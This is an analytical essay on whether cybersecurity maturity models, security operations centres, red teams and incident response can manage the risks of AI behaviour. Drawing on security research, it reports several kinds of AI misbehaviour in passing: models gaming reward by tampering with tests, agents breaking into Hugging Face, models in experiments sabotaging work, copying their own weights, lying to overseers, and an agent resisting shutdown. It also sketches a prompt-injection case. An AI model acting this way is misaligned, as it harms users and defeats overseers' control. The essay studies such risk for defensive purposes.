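# Do cybersecurity maturity models work for managing the risks of AI behaviour?

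## The four security practices and the risk they would be asked to manage

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who would steal, damage or disable them. Its organisational practices include maturity models, security operations centres, red teams and incident response. Security specialists designed these four practices mainly to deal with attackers. Companies that build or use AI models now also face the risk that a model does something harmful when nobody has broken into anything, and the next version of the model may behave differently. It is an open question how far the four practices help an organisation manage that risk.

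These practices appeal to organisations because they already exist, staff know them, and auditors and boards understand the vocabulary. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, urged developers of the most advanced models to use several layers of protection rather than rely on any single one, and pointed to cybersecurity as an unusually rich source of methods. Murray (2025), in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, complained that AI companies were working out their safety practices "in a vacuum" and giving new names to old ideas. With regulation lagging, he wanted them to borrow from cybersecurity, finance and other fields experienced in managing risk. The Cloud Security Alliance has since turned such borrowing into a product, the *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), which grades a company's whole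 AI security programme, including its incident response.

A company could earn a good grade on a maturity model borrowed from cybersecurity for practices that have little bearing on how its AI systems behave. Its directors may then reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the risk is under control.

### The four practices

A maturity model is a graded scale for how consistently an organisation carries out a set of practices. The US *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* explains the idea as crawl, walk, run. Version 2.1, which the Department of Energy (2022) developed with electricity, oil and gas companies, lists 356 practices in ten domains and has levels from 0 to 3. One practice is keeping a list of equipment. At level 1, a water utility would list the machines it cannot run without. At level 2, the list would also include machines that an intruder could exploit, with details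 such as each machine's owner and operating system. At level 3, it would cover all equipment, and staff would update it whenever the system changed. The utility reaches a level by showing that the practices listed for that level are in place.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, sorts alerts and starts the response. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit MITRE, the team has to collect a great deal of data and know how users and services typically behave, because an alert is hard to interpret without knowing what normal activity looks like.

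A red team plays the attacker to test an organisation's security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs these tests for organisations that ask for them. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the method as simulating real malicious operations to assess how well the organisation detects and responds to them. This tests people and procedures as much as software. "AI red teaming", by contrast, usually means probing an AI model or product for harmful or unwanted behaviour.

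In August 2026, CISA published an account of red team attacks on two organisations, carried out at the same time with nearly identical methods. One organisation, in government services, never noticed the intrusion. The other was a water utility, and WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) records that its defenders isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team eventually took full control of both networks, but the utility at least knew that it had an intruder. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, attributed the difference to familiarity with normal activity and to defenders who had the authority to act fast, not to a bigger budget. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that analysts at the other organisation looked at some alerts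 from the intrusion but marked them as false. They could not work out who owned the affected system or what it was for, information that a good equipment list is meant to provide.

Incident response is the planned work of detecting, containing, removing and learning from a harmful event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the current American guidance. Under this guidance, responders first stop the incident from spreading, then delete malicious software, disable stolen accounts and close the holes that let the intruder in, and finally restore systems from clean backups. At the water utility, staff investigated the compromised machines, then wiped and reinstalled them before returning them to their users. The guidance gives seven examples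 of an incident, all of which start with an attacker's action. Its formal definition is wider, covering any event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority" and any violation of the organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

A programmer writes ordinary software as instructions, and when it goes wrong someone can usually find the lines responsible. An AI model of the kind discussed here is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine which output follows from which input. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand. In training, the developer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output falls short of the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model first trains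 on ordinary text by predicting the next fragment. In later stages, the developer rewards outputs that people, other models or automatic checks score highly.

The developer chooses the examples and the scoring, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Usually this is roughly the behaviour the developer intended. But if the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, a model can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by tampering with the tests, and training may reinforce either. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue ends, or use means, that its developers did not intend. Security Boulevard's *What Microsoft Knows About AI Security That Most CISOs Don't* (2025), a trade article, contrasts the deterministic systems that traditional security methods protect with AI systems, which work by statistical inference from patterns in their training data.

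Outputs also vary from run to run. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Testing can therefore miss rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every thousand runs on a certain kind of request. A tester who tries the request 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), but a company that handles a million such requests a day will have about a thousand failures a day.

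Retraining here means any further training that changes the weights, from a small update to a whole new version. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so retraining meant to change one can also change others. Engineers call it a regression when a behaviour that was acceptable before retraining is worse afterwards.

Finally, many models now act as agents. The model still only produces text, but a program around it runs some of that text as commands, which might search a database, edit a file or send an email. The program then feeds the results back to the model, which generates the next step. An agent can therefore delete a file by mistake, whereas a chatbot can only produce a bad sentence that a person may or may not act on. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what the organisation has permitted it to access or change.

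### Three routes to the same harm

Suppose the water utility uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints, and the agent emails a file of customers' names and bank details to a stranger. This could have happened in at least three ways.

An outsider might have attacked the model, for example by sending a complaint with hidden instructions that the agent then followed (prompt injection). Or an employee authorised to use the agent might have misused it by asking for the file in order to sell it. It is also possible that nobody wanted the file sent. The stranger might have been an ordinary customer with a billing query, and the agent might have attached the whole file because one line of it answered the question.

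The term "behavioural failure" covers any case of a model doing something its developer or user did not want, whether or not anyone provoked it. The prompt injection is therefore a behavioural failure provoked by an adversary. The billing query produced an unprovoked failure, which is the hardest kind to manage with tools that come from security. How an incident is classified also depends on the organisation. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was an intrusion for Hugging Face but a behavioural failure for OpenAI.

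Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two mainly by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its property of withstanding intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires something of value, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use. Misuse can be a safety problem, as when a user relies on a model's mistaken medical advice, or a security problem, as when someone tricks a model into writing malicious code. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 instead counts malicious use as part of safety.

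Their illustration comes from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that something changed on the way. This works because noise is undirected, so it very rarely alters the message and the checksum in a way that makes them still match. The checksum fails against Eve, who can intercept the message and wants to change it without Bob noticing. She rewrites it and calculates a new checksum with the same public formula, so Bob's test passes. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, since Eve cannot produce the right code without the key.

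Lin and colleagues conclude that accidents and adversaries call for different tools. That seems right but incomplete, because their example is also encouraging for anyone who wants to borrow from security. The keyed code catches noise as well as Eve's tampering, since any change to the message makes Bob's test fail. A tool made for an adversary can therefore sometimes cover accidents with no extra work. However, Bob has a definite test of whether the message is intact, whichever of the two threatened it, and it is much less clear what the equivalent test would be for an agent's reply to a customer.

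### What would have to hold for a practice to transfer

From here on, a practice "transfers" if the conditions that make it work in security also hold for the behaviour of AI models. A practice may not transfer even if an AI company can adopt it and the same words fit. Four conditions seem to matter most.

One assumption is that there is an opponent whose aims the defender can model. MITRE tells SOCs that they cannot predict attacks without linking malicious activity to likely adversaries. Aims also determine priorities. In the Department of Energy's example, an organisation with no confidential data may worry little about theft and a great deal about an outage. Murray and Lin and colleagues differ on whether there is still an adversary when a model fails unprovoked. Murray holds that most AI risks do have one, but he counts agents that take undesired actions as well as malicious people.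 Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as accidents, where the "adversary" is often just complexity. The difference matters because a defender can work out what a misaligned model would do next, much as with a burglar, if the model pursues some end consistently, but not if its failures are scattered like noise on Alice's line.

Defenders also need a rule or a baseline that shows when something is wrong. For example, a rule might forbid an account from opening the payroll files, while a baseline might record that the account normally logs in from one office during working hours. Nelson and colleagues recommend using both, by continuously monitoring for unauthorised activity and for deviations from expected activity. The government organisation in CISA's test received alerts about the intrusion but had no good way to rank them, and they were hidden among thousands of false alerts,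 many marked as more severe. Some model behaviour is easy to judge by rule. An agent that emails out bank details, for instance, has broken a rule whatever the reason. But a request to draft a letter or repair a program has many acceptable results, and a bad result may look much like an acceptable one.

The third condition is that the system changes slowly enough for findings about it to remain true. A red team's report on an ordinary network is worth paying for because most of that network will still be there when the repairs begin. Ordinary networks do change all the time, which is why the equipment list at level 3 needs updating, but Murray worries about the faster pace of AI, where a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. *Beyond Code Exploits*, by the AI company Scale AI, recommends continuous red teaming for this reason, and Security Boulevard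 describes the most mature organisations as reassessing whenever a model changes substantially. Both leave open how much of the previous assessment still holds after the change.

Last, someone must be able to remove a fault without disturbing the rest of the system. Security teams usually do this with a patch, a change to software that removes a specific fault, and recovery can be as narrow as restoring only the damaged files. Patches sometimes break other things, so this too is a matter of degree. For models, Scale AI wants red-team findings to feed into retraining, which changes weights that many behaviours share. Lin and colleagues warn that fixing one safety flaw may introduce new flaws or new openings for attackers. An organisation can also return to an earlier version of the model, called a rollback, or add a system-level safeguard. This is a protection around the model, such as a filter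 or narrower permissions, that leaves the weights unchanged. Removing the complaints agent's access to bank details would be one such safeguard, and it would work the same way against the outsider, the employee and the innocent billing query.

The four practices depend on these conditions to different degrees. Red teams depend most on the opponent, and SOCs depend most on the baseline. Maturity models need some stability, because a level awarded in January has to mean something in June, and incident response needs faults that can be removed cleanly. Parts of a practice may not depend on any of the four conditions. When the utility's defenders cut off a computer within two minutes, they relied on permission to do so, which an organisation can give its staff before anyone knows what the problem is.

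## What a maturity level measures, and whether it predicts fewer incidents

Maturity models come from software procurement. In the 1980s, several US military projects that relied on software subcontractors ran over budget and finished far later than planned, if at all. The Air Force paid the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find out why. It also wanted an objective way to judge contractors before hiring them. Watts Humphrey, who joined the institute in 1986 after 27 years at IBM, led the work.

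Humphrey borrowed from Philip Crosby's 1979 grid for grading quality management. He added the idea that organisations have to solve their process problems in a fixed order and so cannot usefully skip a stage. He described the scheme in 1988, and the institute published version 1.1 of the full five-level Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1993.

| CMM level | How the organisation works | What an assessor needs to see |
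|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on individuals | Nothing, since every organisation starts here |
| 2. Repeatable | Teams can repeat what worked on an earlier project | Written plans and requirements for each project, and records that staff follow them |
| 3. Defined | The whole organisation uses one standard process | The written standard, training records, and signs that projects really use it |
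| 4. Managed | Managers control the process with numbers | Measurements of defects and performance, and records of what managers did when the figures went wrong |
| 5. Optimizing | The organisation keeps changing the process to remove causes of defects | Analyses of recurring defects, and measurements from before and after each change |

A surgeon who has performed a new operation only a few times is at level 1, because nobody knows yet how often it goes wrong. After several hundred operations with recorded results, the surgeon could be at level 4. The comparison only works if the operation stays much the same.

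Levels 2 and 3 depend on whether a process exists and whether people follow it. Measured results only become essential at level 4, and only about 12% of appraisals under the CMM's successor between 2008 and 2019 ended at level 4 or 5. Below level 4, the link between the grade and software quality was an assumption. The institute itself wrote that predictability and control "are believed to improve" as an organisation climbs the levels, and it described the supporting evidence as "not rigorous".

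Better evidence came later, at least for software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT company. Products made at higher CMM levels had fewer defects for their size. Reaching those levels took extra effort, but the company saved more than that by having fewer defects to fix. This supports the CMM, although the evidence comes from a single firm, which may also have improved in other ways as its level rose. The study could rely on counts of the defects the company found in its own products. Security studies rarely have such a direct measure, because the number of incidents a company records depends partly on how many people are trying to break in.

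### The security descendants

Security specialists reused the structure with different contents. *SoK* (Liyanage, Arachchilage and Russello, 2024), a paper that organises existing research, reports that the CMM's successor inspired a first generation of models for information security. Critics found that those models favoured compliance and tidy processes over the ability to adapt to new threats. The newer cybersecurity models that followed typically have three parts: domains such as access management or staff training, practices within each domain, and levels that put the practices in order.

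The Department of Energy's C2M2 is one of these. At level 1, staff must carry out a practice but may improvise how they do it. Level 2 adds documentation and adequate resources, and level 3 adds policies, named responsibilities and checks on whether the work is effective. Organisations usually grade themselves. The SOC-CMM, which Rob van Os developed from a master's thesis, is a similar model for a single team, the security operations centre. It is used to score the team from 0 to 5, based on questions about its business role, people, processes, technology and services.

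The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is closest to Humphrey's original purpose, because it determines who may win defence contracts. The Pentagon established it in 2019 with five levels, some of which graded how well a company managed its processes. A later revision cut the levels to three and dropped the separate grading of processes. According to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026), Level 2 requirements now "track with" NIST SP 800-171, the government's existing standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. CMMC is therefore now mostly a list of required security measures, despite its name, and the level depends mainly on how sensitive the contractor's information is.

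In July the Pentagon suspended a CMMC requirement that many contractors be certified by an outside assessor from 10 November 2026, but it kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). Government research had suggested that the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs. The underlying security rules remain in place. In *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026), the head of one IT services company calls the idea that "CMMC is dead" a knee-jerk reaction and wrong.

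The Pentagon then asked contractors for their views and received over 1,100 responses totalling more than 10,000 pages. Over half of the respondents supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that CMMC should become more dynamic and rely less on assessments made at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

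Davies's complaint would apply to most maturity models. A CMMC level 2 assessment is valid for three years, and the company states each year that it still complies. A contractor's network can change a great deal in that time, even though networks are fairly stable compared with AI models.

### How one gap changes a grade

Suppose a water utility grades itself in five domains, each with ten practices: three at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The utility reaches a level in a domain only if every practice at that level and below is in place.

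| Domain | Level 1 practices | Level 2 practices | Level 3 practices | Share in place | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment list | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Access to accounts | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 80% | 2 |
| Fixing known flaws | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 90% | 0 |
| Monitoring | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 90% | 2 |
| Incident response | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 2 |

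The utility has 43 of the 50 practices in place, or 86%, and its five levels average 1.8. Despite these scores, it is at level 0 for fixing known flaws because nobody installs patches on the pumps' control computers, which is a level 1 practice. The utility has a written patch policy, a budget, a named manager and an annual review, but an intruder could still exploit the unpatched computers without needing any other gap.

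If the utility starts patching those computers, it adds one practice out of 50, which raises the share in place only from 86% to 88%. But its level for fixing flaws rises from 0 to 3, and its average level rises from 1.8 to 2.4. If its overall grade is the lowest of its five levels, as a strict reading of "every practice" would imply, that grade rises from 0 to 2.

The strict rule has its own faults. It would have given the same 0 if the missing practice had been trivial, and a utility with nine practices out of ten gets the same grade as one with none. It may also push managers towards whatever is easiest to complete. The access team in the example would get no credit for its second level 3 practice, however useful, until it completed the third.

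Even when an average hides nothing, a figure such as 1.8 has no clear meaning, because maturity levels only show order, like places in a race. Going from level 1 to 2 doesn't necessarily reduce risk as much as going from 2 to 3.

Real models handle this in different ways. C2M2 applies the strict rule within each domain, although a practice counts if it is "largely" in place. It reports a level for each domain rather than one grade for the organisation, which would have shown the utility's gap clearly. CMMC level 2 starts from 110 points, one for each requirement, and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each one the contractor has not met. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a temporary pass, but usually only if all its gaps are one-point gaps, and it then has 180 days to close them. This is a sensible compromise because it tolerates small gaps but prevents a high total from making up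 for a serious one, though it still relies on someone's judgement of which gaps are serious.

All of this assumes that people fill in the table correctly. To test that, Schmitz, Schmid and colleagues (2021) gave security experts a description of an invented company, asked them to assign maturity levels to some of its security controls, and compared their answers with a reference solution. Many of the experts did poorly, and they tended to overestimate how well they had done. Experts with some professional backgrounds did much better, and the researchers identified extra guidance that could help, so the problem may be fixable. But if two competent assessors can give the same company a 2 and a 3, any difference in incidents between companies at those levels will be hard to detect.

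Defence contractors may have a similar problem with self-assessment. In *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, Kovacs (2026) reported on two August 2026 surveys by the security firms Kiteworks and CyberSheath. The surveys found contractors increasingly confident about CMMC while their ability to prove compliance lagged. Both firms sell help with compliance, so they have an incentive to find such a gap. But the finding fits what Schmitz and colleagues saw under controlled conditions, and the Pentagon now relies mostly on self-assessment.

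### Do higher levels go with fewer incidents?

There is little direct evidence on whether organisations at higher maturity levels have fewer incidents. Liyanage and colleagues reviewed 43 publications on cybersecurity maturity models to find out which models exist, what limitations organisations run into, and what makes the models hard to adopt. They did not set out to compare incidents across maturity levels, and they describe the effectiveness of these models across different kinds of organisation as "under-explored". The complaints they collected are mostly practical. Small companies lack the staff and money for a comprehensive model, large ones struggle to fit it into their structures, and many users find the models theoretical. These are good reasons why a model might not help, but they do not show how often that happens.

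A survey could address the question more directly by asking organisations about both their security practices and their incidents. Suppose it found higher maturity scores among organisations that had not been attacked.

That would seem to support maturity models, but it would have at least two other explanations. An attack exposes weaknesses, so people at an organisation that was recently attacked may give more pessimistic answers than they would have given a year earlier, which would lower its score. Or the organisations that escaped may have been less attractive targets. A better test would compare only organisations that had suffered an incident, using scores from before it, to see whether those with higher scores recovered faster and lost less.

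Another approach is to test a list of security measures on paper. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that a company has basic protections, and companies need the certificate to win certain government contracts. Researchers invented four companies, drew 200 real software flaws at random, and found that 137 of them could have affected at least one of the companies. The Cyber Essentials measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. Woods and Seymour (*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, 2024) doubt that the real figure is anywhere near that high. The researchers assumed that companies install patches on time, which they often don't. They also picked flaws at random, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws and choose the ones that suit them.

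Researchers would like a dataset that records the security practices, incidents and losses of each of a large number of companies. Companies have usually considered such data too sensitive to share. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues propose using cryptographic methods to calculate statistics for a group of companies without revealing any one company's figures. For now, insurers have the best data because they know which customers filed claims.

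### Which security practices do seem to work

Woods and Seymour used those insurance data. They gathered 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, eleven from industry and seven from universities. Each study had to relate security measures to an outcome that matters to the organisation as a whole, such as an insurance claim, so they left out tests of whether an antivirus program spots a particular virus. The studies yielded 128 variables. Because the studies used different methods, Woods and Seymour looked for measures that ranked near the top in study after study rather than pooling the numbers.

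Attack surface management ranked first. An organisation's attack surface is everything an outsider could try to exploit, and managing it means switching off unneeded services, closing network ports and keeping systems simple. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations that "hardened" their systems this way were 5.58 times less likely to file a claim. The figure for the next best measure in Marsh's study, tight control over administrators' accounts, was 2.92.

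Patch cadence, the speed at which an organisation installs security patches, was the second-best predictor of claims in two studies based on scans of companies' networks by different scanning firms. The insurer Coalition found that customers with at least one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and customers running software that its maker no longer patches were 3.69 times more likely. Patching is one of the two best-supported security practices, but it has only a weak counterpart for AI models.

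Marsh ranked two forms of monitoring third and fourth among eleven measures, although the evidence comes from questionnaires. IBM related 26 factors to the cost of data breaches instead of their frequency. A tested incident response plan ranked third, and a response team ranked fifth. Board oversight and the appointment of a chief information security officer were also associated with lower costs, but ranked only 16th and 18th. These low rankings matter for maturity models because governance of that kind is easy to document and tends to feature prominently in the higher levels.

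Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, reduced the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%. Yet when Marsh compared whole organisations, it was the least effective of the eleven measures, with a ratio of 1.44. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations roll it out inconsistently, leaving some accounts or services unprotected, and that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. Either way, a company's report that it uses multi-factor authentication is weak evidence of how well protected it is.

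Woods and Seymour conclude from results like this that how an organisation implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure, so they doubt that rules requiring specific measures will reduce risk much. This counts against CMMC in its present form, but less clearly against the original idea of maturity, because Humphrey's levels were meant to capture how consistently an organisation does something. A "level 3" rating could come from a good maturity model, which measures what fraction of accounts have multi-factor authentication and how many days a critical patch takes, or from a poor one, which checks whether the organisation has policies on these things.

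Two other findings give some support to grading. One comes from a survey of Israeli firms that covered six basic measures, including a strong password policy, up-to-date systems and encryption. Of the firms that had implemented them, 42% said they had been victims of an attack in the previous year, compared with 80% of the others. A complete set of basics is much like a level 1, so this is perhaps the nearest thing in the collection to a test of a maturity level, though the firms self-reported both their measures and their attacks.

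The other comes from BitSight, a company that scans networks from outside and sells security scores. In its study with Marsh, the only variable that predicted claims better than patch cadence was BitSight's own overall score, which includes patch cadence. So a single grade for a whole organisation can predict incidents. But BitSight's grade summarises the condition of systems visible from the internet and can change as soon as they do, whereas a maturity level usually summarises documents and interviews. BitSight also had an obvious interest in the result.

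Sometimes an organisation's risk changes without any change in its processes. The insurer At-Bay recorded claims from 0.19% of firms that ran their own Microsoft email servers and from 0.07% of firms that used Google's cloud email. A company could switch from one to the other without raising any maturity level, although firms that choose Google may well differ in other ways.

### Why bigger targets make security look useless

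Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers compare organisations that have a security measure with organisations that don't, and the two groups usually differ in other ways. A particular problem in security is that large and wealthy organisations attract more attacks and also buy more security.

Woods and Böhme's *SoK* (2021) shows that a simple comparison can then make more security spending, or even installing updates, look harmful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 large firms and 1,000 small ones, and that a high maturity level cuts the chance of an incident by a third for both.

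| Group | Firms | Firms with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high maturity | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Large, low maturity | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Small, high maturity | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Small, low maturity | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| All high maturity | 1,000 | 164 | 16.4% |
| All low maturity | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |

Maturity helps every kind of firm in the table. But a researcher who ignored firm size would find that mature firms had almost twice as many incidents, and might advise companies not to spend money on maturity. Size is a confounder because it influences both the maturity level and the number of incidents, which distorts the relationship between them.

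A company's size can have a large effect on how many incidents it has. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour include, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. In *The Drivers of Cyber Risk*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 incidents and found that financial firms faced more attacks than other firms but suffered lower costs on average, which they attributed to the sector's greater spending on security. Counting only attacks would have made these firms' security look poor.

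Maturity can also confound studies of individual security measures. Organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, against 81% for organisations without it. But a second login step does not help a company restore its files after an attack. Woods and Seymour think it more likely that the organisations using multi-factor authentication were more mature in general, and so better at recovering. If they are right, some of the benefit credited to individual measures comes from a broader quality of the organisation, which is roughly what a maturity level is meant to measure. This explanation is only a guess about one result, but it is the best argument in this literature that maturity is a real property of organisations.

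Woods and Böhme conclude that once researchers allow for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences in how often organisations get compromised, especially in studies that measure security with several indicators rather than one. So if a comparison that ignores threat and exposure shows no link between maturity and incidents, that is weak evidence against maturity models. But the finding isn't evidence for maturity models either, because the indicators were mostly things like open ports and missing patches, not maturity levels. Nobody seems to have done the same analysis with C2M2 or CMMC levels.

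### The case for using them anyway

Many defenders of maturity models see them as a way to decide what to do next, and don't claim that a level predicts incidents. Liyanage and colleagues describe maturity models as a roadmap that organisations can use to set investment priorities and compare themselves with others in their industry. A water utility with two security staff and a list of 356 possible practices benefits from knowing which ones to start with. C2M2's developers have thought about this for longer than the utility's managers have, and their order is probably better than a salesman's.

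Most of the evidence above does not undermine this defence. Whether assessors put the utility at level 2 or level 3 matters little, so long as they agree that nobody is patching the pumps' software. A shared scale also helps security managers argue for funding, because a director who cannot judge a firewall can still understand that the company is at level 0 and its competitors are at level 2.

CMMC shows the limits of the argument, though. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, defended the programme in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) and warned against loosening the standard. A requirement for contractors can be worth having if it forces neglectful companies to do the basics. But once a contract depends on a level, the level is more than a planning tool. The company has a reason to complete whatever the assessor will check, and the Pentagon needs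 the level to reflect the company's security accurately.

Even as a planning tool, a maturity model is only as useful as the order in which it puts its measures. In security, Woods and Seymour's ranking now provides some way to check that order. It would be a reason to change a model that put appointing a security chief well ahead of patching. The ranking depends on years of insurance claims, and on attack methods changing slowly enough for old data to remain useful. Patching and closing ports, for example, have been good advice for decades. People writing a maturity model for AI behaviour have no comparable record of claims, so for now they have to choose the order largely by judgement.

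## Risk without an attacker

A security team without good incident data can still set priorities by thinking about its attackers. Managers at a water utility might decide that criminals seeking a ransom are the main threat, that such criminals usually get in with stolen passwords, and that passwords should therefore come first. There is an argument that this kind of reasoning fails for much of what AI models do:

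1. Security teams decide what to defend by modelling an opponent's aims, means and costs.
2. Many behavioural failures have no opponent.
3. So for those failures, the tools that depend on an opponent have nothing to work on.

One such tool is threat modelling, which means listing who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. Another is attack-cost reasoning. If stealing the utility's customer file would cost a criminal $50,000 and the file would sell for $10,000, the criminal will probably go elsewhere. Security teams also buy and share threat intelligence, such as a warning that a certain gang has begun targeting water companies. None of this helps with the customer who asked a billing question and received everybody's bank details, because that customer only wanted an answer and there was no attacker to model or deter.

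The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are only partly true.

### How much of security depends on an opponent

Under NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, organisations rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. They also have to allow for attackers responding to a defence by waiting, picking a weaker target, spending more or changing their method. The guide calls this "threat shifting", and it doesn't happen with accidents.

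But the same guide counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threat. In its example, a server could go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. A spare server in another building would help in all five cases. Backups, access limits and careful configuration also help whatever the cause.

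Security teams also have experience of accidents. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of breaches to "miscellaneous errors", down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in 2024. In healthcare, where such errors are a chronic problem, Becker's Hospital Review lists misdelivery, or sending information to the wrong recipient, as the most common kind. Accidents are now a small part of what most security teams deal with, but the falling share doesn't necessarily mean that staff make fewer mistakes, because system intrusion rose from 36% to 61% of breaches over the same period.

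So the first premise is roughly right about how security teams set priorities, but wrong about many of the measures they use. But even the right way to set up a backup depends partly on the opponent. A utility worried only about fires can keep its backup on the same network in another building. One worried about ransomware needs a backup disconnected from the network, because ransomware gangs often delete any backups they can reach.

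### How often nobody is attacking

The second premise is harder to check because nobody has a complete record of AI failures. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of publicly reported incidents as intentionally caused. The repository also reports that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. On these figures, accidents make up at most about half of reported incidents, and their share has been falling.

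However, the most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos. When a fraudster makes a fake video, the system usually does what he asked, so many of these incidents concern what people do with AI more than how models misbehave. The figures also depend on what gets reported, and a fake video of a politician is more likely to make the news than bad advice to one customer.

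In a round-up for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed seven incidents in which agents or coding tools went wrong during ordinary work, for example inside production databases. It also listed five that involved malicious or unauthorised use, and noted some overlap between the groups. These numbers are too small to give a reliable ratio, but they suggest that failures without an attacker are common where companies let agents act.

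It is hard to say whether some cases involve an attacker. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions casual users who give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. These users are trying to make the system fail, but they have no further aim that would help a defender predict what they will try next.

### The model as an insider

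A more serious objection is that the model may be the opponent. Security teams have long dealt with insiders, people with legitimate access who do damage. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat models in sensitive roles as insiders too. They point out that models are now used on classified military networks, and that in experiments models have leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and lied to the people overseeing them. They call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by staff.

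Pistillo and colleagues' case does not require malice, because the official US definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in an experiment does not show that a model will behave the same way in real use.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the analogy to only some failures. It calls a failure misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system did not know the harm would follow. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The paper recommends ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, since there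 is no adversary. For misalignment, it recommends treating the system as an "untrusted insider" and restricting and monitoring what it can do. The boundary is blurry in practice, because the paper's definition of "knowing" includes instinctive biases that the model picked up in training.

The main objection to the insider analogy is that human insiders have motives, careers and a fear of punishment, and insider programmes rely on all three. The US government vets people before giving them access to secrets, keeps vetting them afterwards, and tries to intervene when someone seems to be heading towards a harmful act. Debts or a grudge against a manager can be warning signs. A model has no debts, and the threat of prison can't deter it. Its tendencies come from training, and every copy shares them.

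A model may also behave like a bad insider without any motive that an investigator could find. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a misaligned system need not "want" power or "fear" shutdown. An agent could resist being switched off simply because it cannot complete its task while off.

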